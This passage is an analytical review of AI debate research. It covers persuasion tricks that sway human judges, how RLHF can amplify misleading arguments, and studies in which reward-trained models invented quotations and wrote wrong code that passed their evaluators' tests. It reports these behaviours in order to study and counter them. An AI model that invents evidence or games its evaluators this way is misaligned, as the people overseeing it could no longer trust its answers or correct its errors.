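| Anchoring | Picked one early reason and measured all later evidence against it | After hearing new evidence, a prosecutor insists that a flaw in the alibi "remains the strongest basis for the accusation" |
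| Overlooked fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man | The defence says that one timestamp is uncertain, and the prosecutor replies that the defence wants all electronic evidence ignored |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in technical or legal language | A witness's small mistake about time becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency" |
| Verbosity | Made the case longer by adding a second reason, with its own facts | Muddy footprints link Daniel to the garden, and the longer version adds that he was seen near a gate with a broken latch |

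Jargon and fallacies are clearly misleading, but verbosity may not be, because the extra reason it adds may be a good one. Anchoring is a borderline case because a debater who keeps returning to one point may be distracting the judge from everything else, or may have one very good point.

The team applied the tricks to both the honest and dishonest sides, which shows whether a trick's benefit depends on the debater being right. If the team had rewritten only the dishonest cases, a fall in accuracy would have shown that the tricks can help a false case, but not whether they help a true case equally. Jargon, for instance, might help only a debater with little evidence.

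### A shift of 8.6 points

The main analysis used a logistic model, which is a standard way to relate a yes-or-no choice to its possible causes. Let $P$ be the probability that a judge chooses the debater who spoke first. Let $X$ be 1 if the first debater's case was the rewritten one, −1 if the second debater's was, and 0 in an ordinary debate. The model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+\beta X.$$

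Here $\alpha$ captures how much judges favour the first debater when nobody uses a trick, and $\beta$ captures the pull of the trick. The estimates were 0.448 and 0.366. With these values, the first debater wins 69.3% of the time when using a trick and 52.0% of the time when the opponent uses one. Moving the trick from one side to the other both removes an advantage and creates an opposing one, so Liu and colleagues halved the difference:

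$$\Delta=\frac{69.3-52.0}{2}\approx 8.6\ \text{points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the p-value is .002. A simple count gives the same result. Judges chose the rewritten side in 174 of 297 debates (58.6%). If the tricks had no effect, they would have chosen it about half the time.

In the published figures, judges were right in 51% of ordinary debates, about 60% of those where the honest side used a trick, and about 43% of those where the dishonest side did. The team gave the tricks to both sides equally often, so accuracy across all the rewritten debates was also about 51%.

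So these tricks mislead judges on average only if dishonest debaters use them more, or benefit more from them. Debaters rewarded for winning would have a reason to use them whichever side they argued. No debate in the study had both sides rewritten, so we can't tell whether two tricks would cancel out. They might instead make it harder for judges to see which side had the better evidence, which would lower accuracy without giving either debater an advantage.

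Even without any tricks, judges were right only 51% of the time, far below the 84% in the story debates of Michael and colleagues and the 88% in those of Khan and colleagues. With only 72 judges, true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 63%, and the study had no group that judged without a debate. Still, these debates gave the honest side little or no advantage even before the tricks were added. Tricks might change fewer verdicts in debates where the honest side can produce a decisive quotation.

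### No ranking of the tricks

All four estimates favoured the rewritten side, but none was statistically significant on its own.

| Trick | Judges | Shift towards the rewritten side | 95% confidence interval | p-value | p-value adjusted for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 | .209 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 | .315 |
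| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 | .401 |
| Overlooked fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 | .401 |

The order of the rows means little because the largest and smallest estimates differ by four points, and each is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. A test found no evidence of differences between the four (p = .956). A study would need roughly 250 judges per trick to have a good chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift for each.

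The estimated effect of verbosity fits the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that longer arguments won more often, but here too the longer arguments also had more content. In the necklace debate, the dishonest debater used verbosity, and one judge chose the colonel because that debater's case "highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". The pockets were part of the second reason for suspecting the colonel, so the judge may have been responding to the added reason rather than the number of words.

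More information can be persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, and the evidence suggested this was because they quickly supplied more information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The people being persuaded were in conversations rather than judging debates, where an opponent can dispute the extra information.

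Verbosity doesn't explain the whole result. A rough calculation from the published estimates gives an average shift of about 8 points for the other three tricks (p ≈ .02). For jargon and fallacies alone, the two most clearly misleading tricks, the average is about 7 points but not statistically significant (p ≈ .07). The study is therefore stronger evidence that judges can be swayed by rewriting a case to be more persuasive than that they can be swayed by empty rhetoric.

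### What else could have moved the verdicts

Six language models judged each rewritten debate, and the team kept it only if at least one of them switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise the model generated the debate again. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and a typical attempt at jargon or anchoring might have a smaller effect.

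This selection also makes it harder to say what caused the shift. Two versions of a speech differ in many small ways, and generating new ones until a model's verdict changes favours any persuasive difference, including a clearer sentence or a better explanation of a clue. To test for this, the team could have included rewrites that exploited no bias but were selected in the same way. If those had also gained several points, selection would explain part of the effect.

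The AI judges sided with the rewritten case in 289 of 384 verdicts on the final debates, or 75%, compared with 59% for people. Part of that gap comes from the selection, which used the same models. But the gap also suggests that a trick's success with AI judges is a poor guide to how strongly it will affect people.

A more important limitation is that the opponent never responded to the trick. The team kept the opponent's speeches exactly as they were in the ordinary debate so that nothing else would change. The opponent therefore didn't object when a debater used a straw man, or reply when a debater added a second reason. The experiment shows that judges often don't resist such moves unaided, but it can't show how well a live opponent would protect them, so the title claims more than the experiment tested.

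The ordinary debates also fit the model poorly. Judges chose the first debater in 70.8% of them, while the model predicts 61.0%. They chose the first debater 66.9% of the time when that debater used a trick, which is no improvement on the ordinary debates, and 49.7% of the time when the second debater used one. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a mismatch this large between the model and the results about one time in 25. If the pattern is real, the tricks mainly helped whichever debater was behind.

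Finally, the confidence interval reflects the number of judges but not the number of stories. With only four stories, another set of mysteries could give a noticeably different result. In the study's favour, the team registered its main test in advance, though not the reading-speed limit that caused most of the exclusions.

### Whether speaking first helped

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% of the time when the honest debater spoke second (p < .001). Liu and colleagues conclude that people favour whoever speaks first, and write that their balanced design rules out other explanations. But the honest debater went first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so differences between the stories could also explain the result.

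The accuracies below are for the 242 judges whose written explanations the team analysed.

| Story | Who spoke first | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Our Quarterback Is Missing" | Honest debater | 72% |
| "The Diamond Necklace" | Honest debater | 66% |
| "The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy" | Dishonest debater | 51% |
| "The Missing Briefcase" | Dishonest debater | 29% |

"The Missing Briefcase" would probably be difficult in any order, because a sensible judge could easily disagree with its solution. A famous thief is posing as one of four train porters, and the two suspects are an elegant porter who forgets a passenger's name and a slightly aloof one in a neat uniform. The culprit is the aloof one, because a master criminal supposedly wouldn't forget a name or get flustered.

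The team also reports that judges chose the rewritten side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This gap reflects how often judges chose the first debater overall, so it isn't independent evidence of an order effect. Judges could have favored the first debater because of the order or because that debater happened to have the more convincing case.

A little evidence suggests that the order mattered. When the six language models judged the ordinary debates, they chose the first debater in only 9 of 24 verdicts, so they didn't find the first debaters' cases stronger. But people and models often disagree about what is persuasive. In an earlier study by Carro and colleagues, the model judge showed the opposite pattern, favouring whoever spoke last.

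Showing each debate in both orders would distinguish between the two explanations. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did this by having debaters write simultaneously and then swapping the order of their arguments, which produced 200 debates from 100 pairs of statements. Liu and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because they applied every trick to both the first and the second debater within each story.

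### Judges who noticed the trick

After giving a verdict, judges said whether they had noticed biased debating, which side seemed more biased and what kind of bias it was. They reported some bias in 55% of rewritten debates and 49% of ordinary ones, so a report of bias was only a weak sign that a debate had been rewritten. Only 88 of the 297 judges (30%) correctly named the rewritten side, and 33 of those also identified the bias it exploited. Verbosity was the easiest to identify, but only 21% of the judges shown it did so.

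The 88 judges who correctly named the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014). One explanation is that noticing a trick helps people resist it. However, the judges answered these questions after choosing a suspect. If nobody could detect the tricks but people tended to call the side they rejected the biased one, those who named the rewritten side would mostly be people who had voted against it, which would produce the same pattern. Careful readers might also be better at both noticing tricks and ignoring them, without one causing the other.

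Recognizing the rewritten side didn't make judges more accurate either. Judges who identified it were right 52% of the time, and the rest were right 51% of the time. This is what we would expect if the judges who identified the rewritten side simply distrusted it, since it was the honest side about half the time. Judges need to discount the appeal to their biases but still weigh the evidence that comes with it.

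Judges who said they were familiar with the trick being used were just as likely as other judges to side with the debater who used it. Experience of judging or taking part in debates gave no clear protection either. The most confident judges were right less than half of the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the rewritten side (p = .048). In the story debates run by Khan and colleagues, by contrast, confident verdicts were usually correct. Giving more weight to confident judges could therefore make verdicts less accurate when debates are rewritten to exploit biases.

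### Physical evidence and easier stories

Two researchers sorted the judges' explanations by the main kind of evidence each relied on. Judges who cited physical evidence, such as the marks left by Fiona's heels, were right 77% of the time (43 of 56). The others were right 46% of the time (86 of 186). Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence might help, though they acknowledge that the association doesn't prove that it would.

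The stories explain much of this gap. Of the 56 judges who cited physical evidence, 53 had read debates about the two stories with the highest accuracy. Most of the others had read about the two harder ones. The comparison within each of the easier stories is more informative:

| Story | Cited physical evidence | Cited something else |
|---|---|---|
| "Our Quarterback Is Missing" | 12 of 19 correct (63%) | 31 of 41 correct (76%) |
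| "The Diamond Necklace" | 29 of 34 correct (85%) | 4 of 16 correct (25%) |

Judges who relied on physical evidence did better overall only because of the necklace story, where the physical clue points to the culprit. In the quarterback story, they did slightly worse. The type of evidence judges cited also partly reflects which suspect they chose. A judge who had chosen Fiona would naturally mention her heels when asked why, while many who chose the colonel mentioned his pockets, which the researchers counted as evidence of opportunity. In a story where someone had planted a physical clue, advice to rely on physical evidence could lead judges to the wrong suspect.

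Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the tricks, either. Those who cited it in rewritten debates chose the rewritten side 69% of the time (31 of 45), compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdicts.

### Checklists and explicit criteria

Liu and colleagues propose that, before reaching a verdict, judges assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid, and how each debater answered the other. They base the proposal on the checklists proposed for courtrooms and the scoring sheets used in debating competitions. They didn't test whether this approach would help judges of AI debates.

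Measures such as checklists have reportedly reduced the variation between courtroom judges' decisions. But less variation doesn't always mean more accuracy, because judges who follow the same checklist may all make the same mistake, and training reinforces shared mistakes.

Some evidence about accuracy comes from medicine. In one study of doctors treating children, a computerised reminder system reduced the share of unsafe diagnostic workups from 45.2% to 32.7%. The comparison with debate is loose because a debater who knows the criteria could write speeches to meet them, while a patient's symptoms don't change to fit a doctor's checklist. Judges can also go through a list mechanically, or base their decision on one or two items and ignore the rest.

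The team's screening of its debates is another reason for caution. A language model scored both sides of each debate from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including evidence, argumentation and responsiveness, and the team used only debates in which each side scored at least 27 out of 30. Speeches that the team had deliberately built on fallacies passed this screening. A person comparing two suspects might apply the same criteria better, but general questions about quality evidently don't always expose bad reasoning. A question about how much evidence each side presented could even favour the wordier side.

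More specific questions might work better. A judge could restate each technical claim in ordinary words, or check whether a debater had described the opponent's position fairly. The 68 debates are public, so researchers could randomly give some new judges a checklist of these steps and compare their accuracy with that of judges without one when the dishonest side uses a trick. If the checklist removed the trick's whole effect, accuracy would rise from about 43% to 51%. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 600 judges per group, more than the original study had in total.

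An earlier proposal by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, recommends recording judges' reasons along with the full debate and its evidence. Researchers could use these records to build a model of human biases, and developers could account for those biases in training. Nobody has tested this plan, and the explanations from the detective debates suggest a difficulty. Of 194 explanations of rewritten debates, only 13 referred to a bias, and those judges sided with the rewritten case about as often as judges who mentioned no flaw (62% and 64%). Judges who pointed out a flaw in the reasoning sided with it less often (47%), but there were only 19 of them. People's stated reasons may therefore leave out much of what influenced them, and researchers would still need to compare randomly assigned versions of a debate to find those influences.

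Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use, so the study leaves open whether debaters trained to win would discover them.

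## When rewarding persuasion strengthens misleading arguments

If a trick helps debaters win and developers reward winning, training should make the trick more common. The size of the increase depends on how much of an advantage the trick gives and how far training lets a debater depart from its starting behaviour. The theory is fairly clear, but the closest experiments with people involve a single model arguing without an opponent.

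### How a small advantage becomes a habit

RLHF commonly rewards a model for high ratings and penalises it for drifting from the model it started as. Training then tries to maximise

$$\text{average reward}-t\times\text{drift},$$

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. A small $t$ lets training change the model more. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each output $y$ by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward $r(y)$:

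$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/t}.$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to explain why models become more likely to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. The same algebra works for any feature of an argument. Suppose the reward is the chance of winning a debate, and a misleading move adds $d$ to that chance whatever else the argument contains. If the debater uses the move in a share $q$ of its arguments, then

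$$\frac{q_{\text{new}}}{1-q_{\text{new}}}=e^{d/t}\,\frac{q_{\text{old}}}{1-q_{\text{old}}}.$$

The tricks in the detective debates have an average advantage of $d=0.086$. If a debater starts by using a trick with that advantage 5% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 19, training with $t=0.05$ multiplies the odds by about 5.6, and the debater then uses the trick about 23% of the time. With $t=0.02$, training multiplies the odds by about 74, and the rate rises to about 80%.

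This is only an illustration. The 5% and both values of $t$ are invented, and the advantage came from tricks that had already worked on at least one model judge and that no opponent answered. The 8.6 points are also uncertain enough that, at $t=0.05$, the two ends of the confidence interval give final rates of about 9% and 47%. Real training also only approximates the best solution.

Under the formula, a move that the starting model never uses stays unused, but a rare one can become common. Best-of-16 sampling would rarely find the once-in-1,000 deception, but if that deception added 20 percentage points to the chance of winning, its frequency would rise to about 96% at $t=0.02$.

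### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Suppose a judge reverses a share $e$ of verdicts at random, perhaps from inattention. An argument that would otherwise win with probability $w$ now wins with probability

$$e+(1-2e)\,w.$$

If $e$ is 20%, a 10-point advantage shrinks to 6 points. The better argument still wins more often, so training moves in the same direction but needs more verdicts to reach the same result.

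Suppose two judges are each right in 80% of debates before the debaters are trained. One makes random mistakes. The other is wrong whenever the dishonest debater uses technical jargon, which happens in 20% of debates, and is right in all the rest. If training raises the dishonest debater's use of jargon to 80% of debates, the second judge's accuracy falls to 20%, while the first judge's stays at 80%. Judges' accuracy with untrained debaters can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy with trained ones.

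*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a forum post from UK AISI, describes the same problem for debates that narrow a large question to a small one. Even if people answer 99% of ordinary small questions correctly, trained debaters may bring them mostly questions from the 1% they get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

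UK AISI's partial remedy lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule the human's answers to a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only when she has an argument that survives any set of human errors up to that size. Bob has to commit in advance to a rule for choosing these questions. As in the cross-examination scheme, a saved copy of Bob can apply the rule, and the organisers can test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many.

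It is hard to decide which questions to count. If $\varepsilon$ is a share of the questions people normally meet, the debaters can still concentrate on the bad 1%. If it is a share of the questions that trained debaters produce, someone has to measure how often people get those wrong, and debate is meant for questions without known answers. When a reader raised this, the reply suggested checking some answers with larger teams of experts, or raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little. The second option sets $\varepsilon$ by how high it can go while the system still makes useful progress, so it offers no assurance that $\varepsilon$ is high enough. Another reader worried that the questions relevant to any one debate might be such a small share of all questions that Bob could overrule them all, making it hard for an honest Alice to win.

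### When both debaters use the same trick

In debate, training gives the trick to both sides. Let $P$ be the probability that the judge chooses the honest debater, and let $s$ be the advantage that the honest debater gets from the evidence. A simple logistic model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=s+b_H x_H-b_D x_D,$$

where $x_H$ and $x_D$ are 1 if the honest or dishonest debater uses the trick and 0 otherwise, and $b_H$ and $b_D$ are the strength of the trick for each side. If both debaters use it and it is equally strong for both, the two terms cancel.

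The table gives the model's predictions for a judge who is right 80% of the time without tricks. The basic strength is 0.366, as Liu and colleagues estimated for the detective debates.

| Use of the trick | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | 80% |
| Only the honest debater | 85% |
| Only the dishonest debater | 73% |
| Both, equally strong | 80% |
| Both, twice as strong for the dishonest debater | 73% |
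| Both, and the judge gives the evidence half as much weight | 67% |

Each debater gains by using jargon whatever the other does, so both have an incentive to learn the trick even though its effects cancel out when both use it. A debater training against a copy of itself would still win half of its debates, so developers who watched only win rates wouldn't notice that the debates were filling up with jargon.

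Judges become less accurate if a persuasive trick helps the dishonest debater more than the honest one, or if it leaves less room for evidence. They also become less accurate if the honest debater can neither copy the trick nor expose it. For example, an honest debater can match an opponent's jargon but cannot honestly match an invented quotation, and must instead show the judge that it is false.

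There is little evidence on these three conditions. In the detective debates, tricks changed accuracy by about as much when the honest side used them as when the dishonest side did. But by a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 25 points either way, so there could still be a large difference.

Nobody has measured crowding out directly, since no debate in that study had both sides rewritten. The closest result comes from the one-turn debates of Parrish and colleagues, where arguments seemed to make judges slightly less accurate. But those were whole arguments, and the drop in accuracy may have been due to chance.

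Whether an opponent can expose misleading arguments to human judges is also untested, because Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches fixed. With model judges, Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate about code and logic came from the critic's opening position, and that rebuttals didn't change accuracy. This suggests that replies may not counter misleading arguments, although the debaters in that study weren't trying to mislead.

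Exposing a trick some of the time may not stop training from strengthening it either. Suppose an ordinary argument wins half of its debates, and a trick has five equally common wordings. Opponents never expose four of them, which win 60% of the time, but they always expose the fifth, which always loses. The trick wins only 48% of the time on average, but training can still favour the wordings that work. At $t=0.05$, the formula multiplies the odds of using the trick by about six, and the debater almost entirely drops the wording that gets caught. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training can amplify a feature with a lower average reward if enough of its examples score very highly.

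### Models rewarded for human approval

The best-known experiment with real people had no opposing debater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval for their answers, without instructing them to deceive, and then tested whether people became worse at judging those answers.

In one task, a small language model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and wrote an argument for its choice. The team trained it in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated human verdicts on arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate project, and the other imitated the general preferences of people comparing chatbots on a public website.

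The second task was programming. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it rewarded another small model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot had shown that people checking programs wrote 2.4 tests on average, nearly all of them simple. The correlation between this automatic reward and human ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the human ratings themselves.

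For the final measurements, the team sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the code. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the story. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an output was produced before or after training.

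| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on debate arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

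The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first row, people were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there means its wrong answers became more convincing.

Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained. When the team instead rewarded models for being right, the models' answers improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than training in general, caused the increase in evaluators' mistakes.

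The trained story model invented more convincing evidence. On a question about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read, the original model defended the wrong answer with vague reasoning about publishers saving money. The trained model made up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator agreed with it because of the "statement and statistics". The trained model also quoted real passages selectively, contradicted itself less often and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

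The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its code had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their tests. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but it passed all of the evaluator's tests.

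An opponent could have countered some of this. Software that verifies quotations would have flagged the invented figures, and an opponent could have given the programmer one test that the code failed. Selective quotation and subtle fallacies are harder to counter, as the earlier debates about stories showed. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately built to write bad code, but it did little better than chance on these models.

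### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems they found in this work's code while trying to extend it. The training software cut each story, typically about 5,000 tokens long, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so there was little to learn except how to sound convincing.

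When the critics reran the original code with the chatbot-preference reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the new model but the old shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell but stayed close to chance. Access to the full story therefore accounted for most of the improvement, though the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning also helped.

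Wen and colleagues reply in the forum version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that shortening texts is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They say they hid the story from the reward model, as debate experiments do, to imitate raters with too little time to check a long text.

The first defence is weak, because a company that found most of its training questions unanswerable would presumably fix them. The second is better, but the debate judges in Khan and colleagues' study had verified quotes and an opposing debater to help them. The paper didn't mention either choice. One forum reader concluded that the paper supports only the narrower claim that faulty RLHF can produce a misleading model.

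The critics reran only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Their conference version reports that the software also cut off about 35% of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in the forum version they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The human error rates in the table still measure how people responded to these models, but ordinary RLHF might not produce such models.

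The correction is less reassuring for debate. Accuracy rose in the repaired experiment because the model could earn more reward by switching to the right answer. A debater assigned the wrong answer can't switch, so however much of the story it reads, it can increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively for something false. Only the opponent and the judge can keep that argument from succeeding. In the original proposal for debate, debaters choose their own answers, so a debater could still switch to the right one.

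### Measuring the tilt and correcting for it

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. To test how often the incentive exists, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models.

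For about 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected them. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made the model agree more often on those questions and correct the user more often on the rest. Stronger selection therefore magnifies whichever behavior the reward already favors, and isn't harmful in itself.

Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to the people whose choices train the reward model. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake, which is the belief bias described earlier. The researchers conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions than when someone else rates them. They didn't test this, and their experiment used existing reward models, not new human ratings.

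They also calculate the smallest penalty that would stop a feature from becoming more common. In the simple case above, this penalty equals the trick's advantage, so subtracting 0.086 from the reward whenever a debater used the trick would keep its use at 5% for any value of $t$.

Training debaters not to use a misleading trick requires a reliable way to detect it. People probably can't do this reliably, since most judges in the detective debates failed to identify which side had been rewritten. An automatic detector would also make mistakes, and debaters could learn to exploit them. A penalty on verbosity could also discourage honest debaters from giving a second good reason.

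### Feedback after the consequences

Another remedy changes when people give feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHS* that a rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model first simulates what the user does and what happens next, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before rating the advice.

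In the main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. In one case the customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with half the people using each version. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a buyer who paid $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

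| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, before buyers learned the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. The difference in actual value was statistically significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

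People tested these chatbots, but a larger language model supplied the ratings used to train them. The experiment therefore shows that a simulated rater can teach a chatbot to mislead people, and that hindsight can prevent this, but it doesn't show how human ratings would have worked. The task also has an unusually clear outcome, because the television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

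No one has tried this method in a debate. It might suit a question about what to do, such as whether to choose Alaska or Bali, because a simulation could show the judge whether the passport would arrive in time. It is harder to apply to a question about a story, such as why a captain locked a greenhouse, because a wrong verdict has no consequences to simulate.

Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, even if its own model of the world produces them, because the outcomes don't depend on what it tells the user. This prevents false promises, but a debater could still learn to favour options that the simulator overrates. A simulator accurate enough to judge difficult questions might also make the debate mostly unnecessary.

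### Nobody has trained debaters on human verdicts

No published study appears to have trained debaters on people's verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviewed work on training debaters in October 2026, and that work used AI models as judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did too.

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing this, in a run whose reward model imitated human verdicts on debate arguments. That run produced the largest rise in human error on the stories, but the model argued without an opponent, and the critics didn't repeat the run with the missing text restored.

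Cost is probably part of the reason, since Khan and colleagues' 21 judges gave 953 verdicts in their main experiment, while Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Researchers could spend less by training a reward model on a few thousand human verdicts, training both debaters against it and then bringing in new human judges. They could compare the judges' accuracy before and after the debaters were trained, count how often each side used known tricks, and randomly remove rebuttals from some debates to measure how much they protect judges.

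## Debaters trained to win verdicts from a model judge

The judges in these experiments are AI models, so the results apply to human judges only by analogy. The experiments can still show how debaters change when developers reward them for winning.

The first attempts, Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update from the AI company Anthropic and the 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on QuALITY questions about stories, each with two possible answers. Each debater had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. The 2024 study used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Because the debaters couldn't choose which answer to defend, neither study could test whether rewarding a model for winning verdicts makes its own answers more correct.

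### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger experiment, from August 2026, in which the model did choose its answer. Zachary Kenton, who also led the 2024 study of weak model judges, ran it with colleagues at Google DeepMind. Training repeated these steps:

1. A solver reads a competition mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
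2. A critic reads the problem and the written solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. A judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward $r$ is the share of the eight verdicts that accept the answer, and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

The solver earns the fraction of the eight verdicts that accept its answer, and the critic earns the rest. If six accept it, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

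The solver and the critic are the same model with different instructions, so training changes both. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout and solves about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes the judge, much as a future AI system might overtake its supervisor.

Under these rewards, the critic can earn more by explaining the error when a solution is wrong, but only by misleading the judge when it is right. About three quarters of the solutions were right at the peak of training, so on most problems the critic could gain only by raising an unjustified objection.

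In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and writes that a critic who lies may still be doing its job. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so only the solver needs to end up honest. Irving and colleagues, by contrast, had hoped that honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters.

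The post also predicts that developers will increasingly use AI judges in training because people can't read attempts that run to millions of tokens. People would instead design the rules and audit the results. If that is right, the weaknesses of model judges matter whether or not people share them.

### Accuracy that stayed at its peak

The team compared debate with two other ways of training the solver. In one, the judge saw the solution without a critique, which is ordinary RLAIF. In the other, software rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, which shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect rewards. On problems kept out of training, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true labels. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones:

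$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45.$$

The improvement is only about two points. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of 0.7 to 3.5 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the team treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure is even less certain because the result for true labels comes from a single training run.

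Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak even though its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays accurate even if they train too long.

Slower training could explain part of this difference. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They don't report a run without a critic at the same slow rate, so such a run might also have lasted longer before accuracy fell. But slower training would not obviously explain the higher peak or the different habits the solver developed.

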